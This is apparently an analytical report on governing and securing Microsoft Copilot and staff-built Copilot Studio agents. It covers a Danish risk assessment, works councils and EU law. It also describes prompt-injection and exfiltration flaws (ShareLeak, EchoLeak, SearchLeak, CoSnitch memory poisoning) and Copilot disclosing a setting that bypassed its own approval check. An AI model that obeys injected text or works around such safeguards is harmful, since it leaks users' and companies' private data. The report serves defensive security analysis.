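The first of the 11 risks in the Danish assessment is that nobody in an organisation takes responsibility for the risks of using AI. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It judged this likely. Copilot is added to programs that already have owners, and the agencies didn't expect those owners to take responsibility for Copilot too. If Copilot had no owner, nobody would be responsible for deciding to pause it.

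To fix this, they propose that each public authority name the people responsible, including an administrator who monitors use and checks samples of the logs. With that in place, they lowered their rating of the likelihood from "likely" to "unlikely".

Statens It, which runs IT for about 42,000 government users, wrote the 245-page assessment with Økonomistyrelsen for many authorities to share. It covers three uses of Copilot: general internal work, a support chat about staff and finance rules, and drafting letters and decisions in citizens' cases. It excludes preview features. A separate assessment covers connectors, and each authority has to combine the two itself and add its own circumstances.

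Økonomistyrelsen's data protection officer called the assessment very thorough but noted that much of the reduction in risk depends on governance, instructions, staff behaviour and human checks. A rating of "unlikely" is therefore partly a prediction of how well each authority will manage its staff. The officer's role under the GDPR is advisory, so the decision went to the agency's management, which approved the wider access.

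No regulator had to approve the wider access. The GDPR requires a controller to consult the data protection authority only if the controller concludes that a high risk will remain after its safeguards, and the Danish agencies rated the remaining risk low to medium.

They also considered it likely that Microsoft would add functions that use personal data in new ways. They plan to update the assessment every year and after significant changes, and they advise authorities to have an exit plan. The assessment gives two different cutoff dates for the Microsoft terms it reflects, 27 September 2025 and 15 November 2024. Both fall before Anthropic and OpenAI became subprocessors. An annual review could easily miss a change like OpenAI's, which came with 15 days' notice, unless someone was also reading the notices.

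### Works councils

In several European countries, employees elect a works council to represent them in dealings with management. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026) describes the German council's right of co-determination as a veto. An employer can't go ahead with a measure covered by that right unless the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides in its place.

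The right covers software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. It can apply even if nobody plans to use the software that way, and Germany's Federal Labour Court has applied it to company-wide use of Office 365, according to ADVANT Beiten's *Zuständigkeit des Gesamtbetriebsrats bei unternehmenseinheitlicher Nutzung von Microsoft*. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains that a council can also ask a court to suspend an AI system already in use. Few other outside checks can stop a system after its launch.

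Microsoft had to persuade its own works councils to accept Copilot. Microsoft (2024) reports that the German council initially resisted, partly because Copilot could rank employees' performance in a meeting if asked. The council later agreed to "conditional tolerance", which let employees use Copilot under restrictions while the review continued. Irina Chemerys, who managed the process for Microsoft, said AI was developing too fast for anyone to review every aspect. The French councils held weekly sessions on new technologies and gave their approval in February 2024.

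The councils' objections also changed the product. Kimmijser writes that Microsoft developed a "Workplace Harm" filter in discussions with works councils, which helps stop Copilot from judging employees on the basis of their workplace messages. But one reason Privacy Company gave for SURF's two medium ratings was that institutions couldn't turn off or adjust Copilot's filters, including this one, which raised concerns about whether Copilot's answers were complete.

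Each body had a limited remit. A German regional court ruled in December 2024 that works councils have no enforceable say over data protection, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025). Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) concern harm to people, so they might not cover a refund agent that gave away the shop's own money.

Approvals can also become outdated. Edith Dubuisson, who worked with the French council for Microsoft, said that Copilot "is not proactive in what it does". In November 2026, Microsoft introduced Autopilot as a "proactive agent". A council that had accepted Copilot based on Dubuisson's description would have good reason to review its approval before employees got Autopilot.

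### Legal duties in December 2026

Under the GDPR, the shop needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. It may use only the data it needs, and only for purposes compatible with those for which the data was collected. It has to keep the data secure and reasonably accurate, tell people how it uses their data, and give them access to that data. These duties apply whether an employee or an agent reads the complaint.

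It is less clear whether the shop needs a DPIA. European guidelines list nine warning signs and advise that two are usually enough to require one. The Danish agencies counted at least four for Copilot: sensitive data, large-scale use, vulnerable people and new technology. A small shop might count only new technology, conclude that it needs no DPIA and never write down an overall assessment.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Refusing a refund for a kettle is probably too minor, but rejecting a job application could qualify. The Danish data protection officer stressed that the test is how people actually use Copilot, regardless of the policy. Approving every draft without reading it might therefore not count as human involvement.

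The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps choose job applicants but not AI that handles refunds. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed these duties, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For high-risk uses such as recruitment, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

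The delay applies to employers' duty to tell employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Covington still lists that duty in its July 2026 overview for employers. In Germany, the works council's own rights apply in the meantime, although the governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI.

The new prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 have little bearing on ordinary office agents, because they cover the creation of certain kinds of harmful material. An organisation using an AI system breaks them only if it uses the system for that purpose, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

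An agent's legal category can change after the purchase. If the employee who built the refund agent later had it sort job applications too, the shop would be using it for a high-risk purpose, and the buyer who signed the contract might never find out.

### Did anyone decide on the total?

Suppose the kettle shop bought Copilot to summarise email. The administrator left a connector to the order system switched on, and an employee built an agent to look up orders. A manager gave the agent a login that could issue refunds. After a month without problems, the team stopped reviewing each refund under $40. An email from a stranger could now cause the shop to pay out money, though nobody there had been asked whether that was acceptable.

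Each change was small and reversible, and the person who approved it had the authority to do so. But each approver compared the change with the previous day's setup, and nobody compared the result with the original one. The order lookup was fairly harmless while the agent couldn't make payments, and the manager's login was less dangerous while an employee checked every refund. Five reasonable approvals could therefore add up to a setup the shop would have refused if someone had proposed it all at once.

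The default-on changes and the Danish agencies' first risk suggest that access can easily widen without anyone making an overall decision about it. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has counted the companies that have made such a decision.

Økonomistyrelsen's management approved Copilot for three defined uses and made approval conditional on the safeguards. This case shows that leaders can decide what the whole system may do, but the decision took a long assessment and several kinds of expertise. A board that approves an "AI programme" with a budget and a list of goals has decided much less, and may not know that an agent can issue refunds even if it knows how many licences the company bought.

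Many customers also refused or waited. Most Microsoft 365 seats still had no paid Copilot licence in the summer of 2026, though price may explain much of that. In 2024, the US House of Representatives banned congressional staff from using the commercial version of Copilot because it might send data to unapproved cloud services, according to The Decoder's *US House of Representatives bans Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot for congressional staffers*. The European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on lawmakers' work devices in February 2026, but Cyber Daily reports that Parliament wouldn't name the features, so it's unclear whether Copilot was among them.

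SURF's refusal is the strongest evidence that customers can limit these products. Within nine months, Microsoft had taken or announced measures on all four high risks. But SURF negotiated alongside the Dutch government and for a whole sector. The kettle shop has no such influence. Refusing is also easier before a purchase, when the customer has to agree, than afterward, when new features can arrive by default.

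Being able to stop using an agent is also a protection. The Danish agencies point out that Copilot is only a support tool, so an authority could do its work without it, though they accept that this would take more staff time and slow down cases. Both problems are likely to grow as staff come to rely on the tool. Somebody also has to see a reason to switch an agent off, and may not see one until it has paid refunds it shouldn't have.

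Releasing every function to everyone at once would almost certainly have been worse than taking small steps, mainly because small steps reveal faults while few people are affected. Microsoft's works councils found the performance-ranking problem during an early rollout, and Microsoft responded with a filter. The Danish agencies plan a two-month trial with selected employees before wider use.

But a trial tests an agent only with the access and checks in place at the time. If the shop's agent could only look up orders during a two-month trial, the trial wouldn't show how the agent would handle dishonest refund claims. The shop would need a new trial when the agent got the manager's login and another when the team stopped checking small refunds, and someone would have to be responsible for ordering them.

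## What happens when employees who do not program build agents?

One employee could build the shop's refund agent because it was a low-code agent, built with forms and plain-language descriptions instead of programming. Microsoft lists three places where staff can build low-code agents: a SharePoint site, the Agent Builder inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Copilot Studio. Agents made in SharePoint or Agent Builder mostly answer questions. Copilot Studio adds triggers and links to other services, so an employee who wants an agent to take actions will probably use it.

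### Maria builds a travel agent

Suppose Maria works in the finance department of a company with 400 employees. Every week she handles 30 travel requests and spends ten minutes on each, checking the price against the travel policy and the team's remaining budget. That takes five hours, so she decides to have an agent do it.

In Copilot Studio, she describes the job in a few sentences and attaches the travel policy. She adds a connector to the SharePoint site where the finance department keeps its budgets, and another to Outlook so the agent can email approved trips to the company's travel agency. Colleagues will talk to the agent in Teams.

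She still chooses whose login the agent's tools use and who may talk to it, and those two choices largely determine how much harm it could do.

### Choosing the login

For each tool, Maria can either require users to sign in themselves or have the agent use her login. Microsoft recommends the builder's login for low-risk uses, such as looking up a weather forecast or a support team's phone number. It recommends the user's login where only certain people should see the data.

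Only Maria and five colleagues can open the budget site. If a salesperson asks about a trip and the tool uses the salesperson's login, SharePoint denies the request and the agent can't check the budget. If the tool uses Maria's login, the agent works for everyone. Shared agents often end up with their creator's credentials because the safer setting, which uses each user's own login, makes the agent fail for people without access.

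An employee described the same problem on Microsoft's support forum in January 2026. The employee had read-only access to ServiceNow and wanted colleagues to get answers from it through an agent. A reply on the forum was wrong, but a coworker then pointed out the option for "maker-provided credentials", and the agent worked. Colleagues could not change tickets through the agent because the employee's access was read-only, but they could now get data that their own accounts might not have shown them.

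Sources disagree about whose login an agent's tools use by default in Copilot Studio. Microsoft (2026) writes that tools use the user's login by default and that builders see a warning if they switch to their own, but the same article says the builder's login is the default for "certain tools". Maxwell-Stewart, who works for BeyondTrust, a company that sells software for managing access, says in *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that the builder's credentials remain the default. The default may differ from tool to tool, in which case a company can't rely on either source and has to check its agents. Microsoft provides a ready-made search that lists published agents using their builder's login.

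The setting that lets administrators forbid creator's credentials was slow to arrive. Microsoft first planned its general release for 19 September 2025, according to HANDS ON tek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication*, a copy of Microsoft's notice. Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), instead lists September 2025 as the start of a preview. A later notice, copied by itelio, gives 25 August 2026 for general release. At Maria's company, the block would close the route to the budget site, but it would also stop the agent from checking budgets for most of its users.

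### Choosing the audience

A new agent in Agent Builder is private until its creator shares it with named people or groups, or with anyone in the organisation. By default, Microsoft lets any employee share an agent with the whole company without anyone reviewing it.

Administrators couldn't restrict agent sharing until October 2025. A Microsoft employee posting as michaelgoad (2025) wrote in *How to Control Agent Sharing in Copilot Studio Lite (Agent Builder)* that administrators had wanted such a control "for a long time". Microsoft left the default unchanged and told them they needed to act only if they wanted different permissions, though it recommended a review. In February 2026 it gave firmer advice, telling companies to limit sharing to role-based groups and set rules for when an agent may be shared with everyone.

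Restricting the setting doesn't withdraw agents that employees have already shared. The same is true in Copilot Studio, where administrators can cap how many people may use an agent. Microsoft sets no cap by default, and a cap applies only to agents that require users to sign in. Administrators need a separate policy to forbid agents that anyone can use without signing in.

Other agents can also use an agent that an employee builds. Copilot Studio's Connected Agents feature lets agents use one another's abilities and is on by default for new agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*. Researchers at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, showed that an attacker could use the feature to trigger an agent's tools unnoticed.

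The table shows how login and audience combine in Maria's case.

| | Shared with the six finance staff | Shared with all 400 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Tool uses each user's login | Staff see budgets they could already open | Most employees get no budget answer |
| Tool uses Maria's login | Little changes, unless Maria can open more than her colleagues | 394 more people can get information from the budget site |

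Maria's login is a reasonable choice for an agent that only finance staff use. It is also reasonable to share an agent with the whole company if it applies each person's permissions.

The way Maria attaches files also affects who can see their contents. Like Copilot, an Agent Builder agent respects SharePoint's permissions. When the creator shares the agent with specific people, Microsoft can also share the underlying files with them, if the creator has the right to share those files. Colleagues keep that access even after they lose access to the agent. Files uploaded directly into an agent can have weaker protection, because the agent often retrieves them without checking who is asking, according to Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon*.

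### How far Maria's agent reaches

Maria sets the agent to use her own login and shares the agent with everyone. Her setup of the SharePoint tool determines what employees can learn from it. If she limited it to the list of travel budgets, they can ask about travel budgets. If she let the model choose which file to open, the agent might reach anything on the finance site, perhaps including a plan for redundancies. Maria might never notice the difference, since both versions answer her test question about a trip to Lyon.

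In March, Maria moves to the HR department, and her login gains access to personnel files. The agent uses her login, so it gains that access too if the model can also choose the site. IT now has to decide whether to remove her old access to the company's budgets. The agent can't check budgets without it, but keeping it just for the agent means that an HR employee can still open them.

In September, Maria leaves and IT disables her account. Tools that use her login should stop working, but the agent can still answer from the travel policy she attached. If the hotel limit has since fallen from $180 to $150, the agent may keep approving rooms at $180. If Maria had pasted a key for the travel agency's website into the agent, that key could also keep working. Microsoft calls such agents "orphaned" and warns that they may continue to run and access data with nobody responsible for them.

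A second owner would reduce this problem. Agent Builder now allows several owners per agent, according to Topedia's *Copilot Agent Builder supports multiple agent owners and a redesigned sharing experience*. In Copilot Studio, co-authors can edit, share and publish an agent, but Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* says they can't delete it.

Otherwise the administrator has to step in. From late August 2025, a card in the admin center listed agents with no owner, according to Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls*. There, administrators could block or delete agents made in Agent Builder, but they had to manage Copilot Studio agents, like Maria's, in a separate inventory. Since May 2026, they have been able to transfer ownerless agents to managers in bulk, according to Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions*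 (2026). An administrator had to start each transfer, though automatic rules were planned for later. After a transfer, Maria's former manager would own an agent whose instructions, tools and login someone else had chosen.

No one knows how many agents have lost their owner or fallen out of use. Microsoft's customers can search for their own agents whose owner's account is disabled, and for published agents that nobody has used for 30 days, but Microsoft hasn't published totals. PC Gamer reported a 2024 estimate by Zenity that the average large US company had about 3,000 Copilot Studio bots and that 63% of them were discoverable online. The figures came without an explanation of how they were calculated, and they don't show how many of the bots were ownerless or unused.

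### ShareLeak

Only colleagues talk to Maria's agent, but many staff-built agents handle text from strangers. ShareLeak, a flaw in Copilot Studio, showed the risk of this. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2026-21520, with a CVSS severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

The security firm Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025 in agents that process forms submitted through SharePoint. A customer might use such a form to send a question, and the agent might look up the customer's record and reply. Copilot Studio placed the text from the form's comment field next to the agent's own instructions without reliably separating the two, so someone could write a comment that passed for a system instruction.

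In Capsule's test, the agent then collected customer data from connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to an outside address. The data included names, addresses and phone numbers, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click anything.

VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Microsoft's safety checks flagged the request as suspicious, but the data went out anyway. The data loss prevention rules didn't stop the email because the agent sent it with an Outlook tool it had permission to use.

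Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and fixed it on 15 January 2026, 52 days after Capsule found it. Customers didn't have to do anything. Capsule published its account on 15 April, the day it also announced $7 million in funding for a product that checks agents' actions. It had a commercial reason to make the flaw sound important, but Microsoft's own severity rating was "critical". STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the flaw as not exploited, so Capsule's demonstration is evidence of what could have happened rather than of a theft. (Capsule reported a similar flaw, PipeLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce.)

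The flaw was Microsoft's, but the possible damage depended on how the builder had set up the agent. It required an agent that took text from outsiders, read customer records and could send email to an address chosen while it was running. A builder would see no sign that text in a comment field could direct the email tool. Microsoft advises builders to fix the recipients in advance or limit email to approved domains. Maria could do this without limiting what her agent does, since it writes only to the travel agency. It's harder for an agent that has to reply to any customer who fills in the form.

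### Other tests of Copilot Studio agents

Microsoft had fixed a similar problem seven months before ShareLeak. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity copied a customer-service agent that McKinsey had built and Microsoft had shown in a promotional video. An email from any sender would start the copy. Zenity connected it to a small customer file and a Salesforce database, then sent it an email containing a prompt injection. The agent replied with the contents of the file, and after another email it sent back dozens of customer records.

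Zenity tested one simplified replica, so its result doesn't show that McKinsey lost any data. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, issued a fix after two months and paid an $8,000 reward. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security firms' reports but calls Zenity's "sobering reading". Zenity's tests suggested that the fix mainly filtered out suspicious wording. Sharbat warned that attackers could always find other wording, and Capsule's discovery later that year supports him.

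The security firm Tenable built a test travel-booking agent for customers and filled it with invented names and card numbers. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes two design mistakes that a careful beginner could easily make. The first was to assume that a tool that fetches one booking at a time would show each customer only one booking. The agent could run the tool repeatedly, and when asked for several bookings it returned other customers' card details. The second was to let customers change their bookings through a permission that covered every field in the record, including the price. The testers used a prompt injection to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

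Tenable's restrictive instructions for the agent didn't prevent either result. Like Zenity, Tenable tested a single agent that it had built itself, and it reports no response from Microsoft. The mistakes are still instructive because they would remain even if Microsoft blocked every prompt injection. A tool that can fetch any booking needs a check on who is asking, and a customer should never have permission to edit the price.

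Less evidence comes from real companies. Zenity Labs searched for the web pages that Copilot Studio creates for its agents and found tens of thousands. One agent exposed a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company. The total isn't a count of mistakes because, as Zenity Labs points out, many companies want customers to use their agents.

Some agents were public because of Microsoft's defaults. Copilot Studio agents originally needed no sign-in unless the builder required it. They also used their creator's credentials by default "for many months", according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024). Together, these settings let strangers on the internet use an employee's access, Zenity's Bargury told Dark Reading in *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy*. After Zenity raised the problem, Microsoft made sign-in the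 default and added warnings for builders who turn it off.

### Are these just new macros?

Office staff have automated their own work for decades. A macro is a small program inside a document or spreadsheet, and an employee can often make one by recording a series of steps. Robotic process automation (RPA) repeats clicks and keystrokes across several programs, for example to copy invoices from one system to another.

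Many of Maria's problems would be familiar to anyone who has inherited such a tool. Its author leaves, the rules change, and the department discovers it depends on a spreadsheet nobody understands. RPA tools often ran under a stored login with too much access. Zenity Labs calls sharing the creator's credentials a recurring problem in low-code apps, and one of its researchers showed in 2023 that guest users could exploit those credentials to copy whole company databases.

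Macros also show how long a risky default can last. The Melissa virus spread through a Word macro in 1999, but Microsoft didn't begin blocking macros in files from the internet by default until 2022.

The main difference from macros is that the text an agent reads can change what it does. A macro that copies customer comments into a report handles them all the same way, but an agent may treat one as an instruction. Microsoft (2026) therefore compares an agent's tools to the ability to run code, because someone who can influence the agent's plan can make it carry out operations its builder never intended.

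When a form changes, an RPA tool often stops with an error. Maria's agent may improvise instead. This is useful when a colleague writes "Lyon, back Thursday", but it could also produce an incorrect approval that looks correct.

Sharing an agent can also share its builder's permissions. If Maria gives a salesperson an agent that uses Maria's login, the salesperson gets her access. Emailing the salesperson her budget macro wouldn't have this effect, because a macro normally runs with the access of the person who opens the file.

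Copilot Studio agents are easier to oversee than spreadsheets because they run in Microsoft's cloud, where an administrator can list them and shut one down. An IT department in 2005 had no comparable way to find every macro on its employees' computers.

### The case for letting staff build them

Maria knows which trips are urgent, which managers forget to give a budget code and which parts of the policy people misread. A professional developer would have to learn this from her, and saving five hours a week is probably not enough for an IT department to make the project a priority. Without low-code tools, Maria would probably keep doing the work by hand.

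Maria could also turn to a tool the company hasn't approved. Microsoft cites a 2025 survey in which 29% of employees used unsanctioned AI agents for work. The figure doesn't show that bans caused this, and Microsoft benefits from the conclusion that companies should offer an approved builder. But the concern is reasonable, because if Maria pasted the budgets into a personal account with another AI service, the company would have no list that included the agent and no setting to turn it off.

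Some employee-built agents are riskier than others, so a company doesn't have to ban them all or allow them all. If an employee builds an agent that only she uses, with her own login, it gives nobody else her access. The agent is worth reviewing when she shares it widely, when it uses her login for other people, or when it starts reading text from outside the company.

Microsoft has a review process that could cover the first of these cases. An employee can submit an agent made in Agent Builder to their company's catalogue, where an administrator must approve it before colleagues can find it in the agent store. But under the default settings, the employee can skip the review by sending all 400 colleagues a link to the agent.

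## What did the failures of Microsoft 365 Copilot show?

Maria's company could have reviewed the choices that made her agent risky. It has less control over Copilot, because Microsoft writes the software, runs it and builds most of its safeguards. Between January 2025 and August 2026, researchers and customers reported a series of faults in those safeguards. Some would have let an outsider take a company's data. In others, a rule stopped working or a log left out files that Copilot had opened, without any attacker being involved.

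### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and published its account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the problem.

Suppose a stranger sends the kettle shop's purchasing manager an email that looks like routine guidance for staff, and she ignores it. A week later, she asks Copilot what the shop pays its kettle supplier. Copilot searches her mailbox and files and retrieves the supplier's contract, but also the stranger's email, because part of it resembles her question. Copilot gives both to the model along with her question. The email contains an instruction to take the most sensitive information available and add it to a web address that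 leads to the stranger's server. If the model follows the instruction, the manager's browser automatically contacts that address while displaying the answer, and the stranger learns what the shop pays.

Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the manager had to use Copilot, and Copilot had to retrieve that email. Aim made this more likely by having the email cover many common workplace subjects. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Copilot scans emails in the background, which would make the attack possible even if the manager never asked a question. Ravia and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in the academic case study *EchoLeak*, instead describe Copilot retrieving the email in response to a question. On their account, an employee who never used Copilot couldn't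 have lost data this way.

The attacker could take anything Copilot had gathered for a conversation, including earlier messages in the chat and the files and emails it had retrieved. This is less than the whole mailbox, but employees tend to ask Copilot about things that matter to their work, so their questions would lead it to retrieve material useful to the attacker.

Microsoft had anticipated such attacks, and four safeguards should have stopped or exposed this one. A filter scanned incoming text for prompt injections, but Aim had worded its email like an ordinary request to a colleague. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but missed some of them. The browser loaded content only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that could forward requests to an outside server. Copilot also normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the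 manager, but the email could include an instruction not to cite it.

Copilot's permission filter worked correctly but did not stop the leak, because the manager was allowed to see everything that leaked. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

Aim sold protection against attacks like this, and Ravia's article recommends that protection. But Microsoft confirmed the flaw. According to GCVE (2025), a public record of the flaw, Microsoft gave it a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both judged that the attack was simple, needed no account and could expose a lot of confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because it also judged that the harm could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker might be able to alter some information.

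Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak in April 2025 and found further problems in May. It then completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" for a fix. He thought this was partly because the flaw was so new that Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain it to them.

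Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded its exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after Aim disclosed the flaw publicly. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their paper's full title, but they too report no known attack. The only known cases of data being extracted were Aim's tests on the real product.

### Did the fault come back in 2026?

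Varonis, another data security vendor, reported three Copilot flaws in 2026. The first, Reprompt, was in the consumer version. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), one click on a link could give an attacker the victim's name, location and details from past chats. The attack kept running after the victim closed the chat.

The second, SearchLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that the technique from the consumer product also worked in the business one, where the researchers had expected stronger protection. An attacker would send an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft website. The link contained a request that Copilot handled as if the employee had typed it. Ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link because the address belonged to Microsoft, as The Hacker News' *One-Click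 Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out.

SearchLeak needed a click, which EchoLeak did not, but it gave the stranger more control. The stranger could choose what Copilot searched for in the emails, calendar and files the purchasing manager could open, instead of waiting for the manager to ask about something valuable, as EchoLeak required. Varonis demonstrated this by taking the subject line of an email. Subject lines sometimes contain the one-time codes that people use to sign in to other services.

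The data left by a familiar route. Copilot made dangerous content in its answers harmless only after it had finished writing them, and by then the browser had already acted on it. The browser's list of approved sites failed again because it included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which could be made to contact an outside server. Aim had described the same weakness in a Teams service a year before Varonis published its findings.

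Microsoft's 4 June notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates SearchLeak "critical" but gives it a CVSS score of 6.5, largely because the employee had to click. The US vulnerability database scored it 7.5. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and listed it as not exploited.

CoSnitch followed in August. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes it as a way to steal data from services connected to Copilot, such as Gmail and Google Drive. Varonis writes about the danger to businesses, but the flaw was in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) lists only that version as affected. A company could still have been at risk if an employee had connected a personal Copilot account to a service containing work material.

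CoSnitch also let an attacker plant instructions in Copilot's memory, which carries over from one chat to the next. If someone asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, text on the page could add an instruction to that memory. The instruction would remain until the user found and deleted it, even if they changed their password. In one test, a planted instruction made Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless.

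Varonis discovered part of CoSnitch by asking Copilot why a request couldn't run without the user's approval, then following up each answer with another question. While explaining that the protection was secure, Copilot described an undocumented setting that turned out to bypass it.

Microsoft's patches therefore seem to have worked against the particular attacks they targeted, but the same general type of attack kept returning. Microsoft also published other flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could disclose information. GCVE (2026) lists one in the Android app from 13 March, MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists another from 19 March, and CVELogic's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists one from May. These records contain little information about causes, and the list may have grown partly because more researchers were looking.

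### Private data, outside text and a way out

Willison (2025) calls the problem underlying EchoLeak a "lethal trifecta". A system is open to this kind of data theft if it can access private data, read text that an attacker can influence, and send information out.

| Flaw | Private data | Outside text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Whatever Copilot had gathered for the conversation | A stranger's email | A web request passed on by Teams |
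| SearchLeak | Emails, calendar and files the employee could open | A request inside a link | A web request passed on by Bing |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | Connected accounts and past chats | A link or a web page | Copilot's own ability to open web pages |

Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents the theft. If Copilot never read the stranger's email, that email couldn't expose the contract. If it read the email but had no access to the contract, it would have little to give away. If it could read both but couldn't contact anything outside the company, the stranger would receive no data, though the manager might get a strange answer.

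But customers pay for this combination, and even handling the complaint about the broken kettle requires all three parts. The shop could split the work between separate tools, but it would lose some of the convenience it bought the product for.

Finding a way to get data out has also become easier. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own at the time of EchoLeak, so Aim had to find a route that Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft has since introduced agents that are designed to send messages and fill in web forms. In ShareLeak, the Copilot Studio flaw, the agent sent the data out through an email tool it had permission to use. Requiring an employee's approval can still block such a message, if the employee notices what is in it.

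### Why patches left the weakness in place

Microsoft can fix one of these flaws by blocking a type of link or stopping a service from contacting outside servers. But the model still reads the employee's question and the stranger's email together, which Gruss calls "the basic design flaw".

A better filter for incoming text would help, but attackers can always find other wording, as Sharbat warned about Copilot Studio. Ravia adds that good examples for training such filters are scarce. If a filter catches 99% of malicious emails, an attacker who tries 200 sufficiently different versions could expect about two to get through. The attacker could test them privately in their own Copilot account, then send the shop only a version that worked. If Microsoft uses the same filter for all its customers, that version may also work against many other companies.

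Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping emails from outside the company separate from its internal documents and labeling each passage with its source. The model could then treat outside text only as information. But labels work only if the model follows them, and a model that sometimes follows a stranger's instructions may also sometimes ignore labels.

Strict separation doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it reduces Copilot's usefulness more. If Copilot could never combine a customer's email with an internal record, it would have trouble answering "What did we promise the customer whose kettle arrived broken?" Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot might ignore relevant information under their approach.

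Restricting outgoing data is probably more worthwhile than trying to make the model ignore malicious instructions. If Copilot's answers could not make a browser contact an outside server, EchoLeak would have failed even if the model had followed every instruction in the email. Microsoft had tried to enforce roughly this rule, but both flaws in the business version bypassed it through an approved Microsoft service. Engineers can check a list of approved services entry by entry, which they cannot do with a model's behavior, though they have to check again whenever a service changes.

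The patches were still worthwhile. Aim spent about three months studying Copilot and had to combine several weaknesses. The SearchLeak attack needed three, and according to Varonis it would have failed if any one of them had been missing. Each patch therefore forces an attacker to find a new combination, even if it doesn't make the model any better at identifying whose instructions to follow.

### A confidentiality rule stops working

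In early 2026, without any attack, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails even though customers had set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to exclude them. On 3 February, Microsoft acknowledged in advisory CW1226324 that Copilot was using labelled messages in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a "code issue" and that other folders didn't appear to be affected.

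The same article says customers first reported the problem on 21 January. The Stack, which saw Microsoft's alerts, found it unclear whether that was the date of the first complaints or of the software update that broke the rule, so the fault may have begun earlier. Microsoft identified the cause and began releasing a fix within three hours of logging the problem. But on 19 February, more than four weeks after 21 January, the fix had still not reached some customers.

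An administrator could easily have missed the warning, because Microsoft's first alert described Copilot Chat as "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a problem with the quality of the summaries. According to The Stack, the advisory went largely unnoticed for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it.

In its public statement, Microsoft didn't say how many customers were affected. The bug mattered only to companies that used both the labels and the rule, so the total number of paid Copilot seats at the time, about 15 million, isn't a useful estimate. On 18 February, Microsoft said it was contacting "a subset" of affected users.

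According to the statement, the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The messages were in the employee's own folders, and the bug didn't open them to colleagues or strangers, which is an important limit on the harm. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot could presumably also read incoming messages quoted in sent emails, but the employee would already have received those.

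Still, a company sets such a rule to keep the text out of Copilot, not to hide an employee's own email from that employee. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that the issue was whether the AI had permission to process the messages, which it did not. The rule exists partly to prevent accidental disclosure. Suppose the kettle shop's owner has drafted a confidential email about closing a branch. If she asks Copilot to prepare notes for a staff meeting, it might include the closure, and she might share the notes without checking every line.

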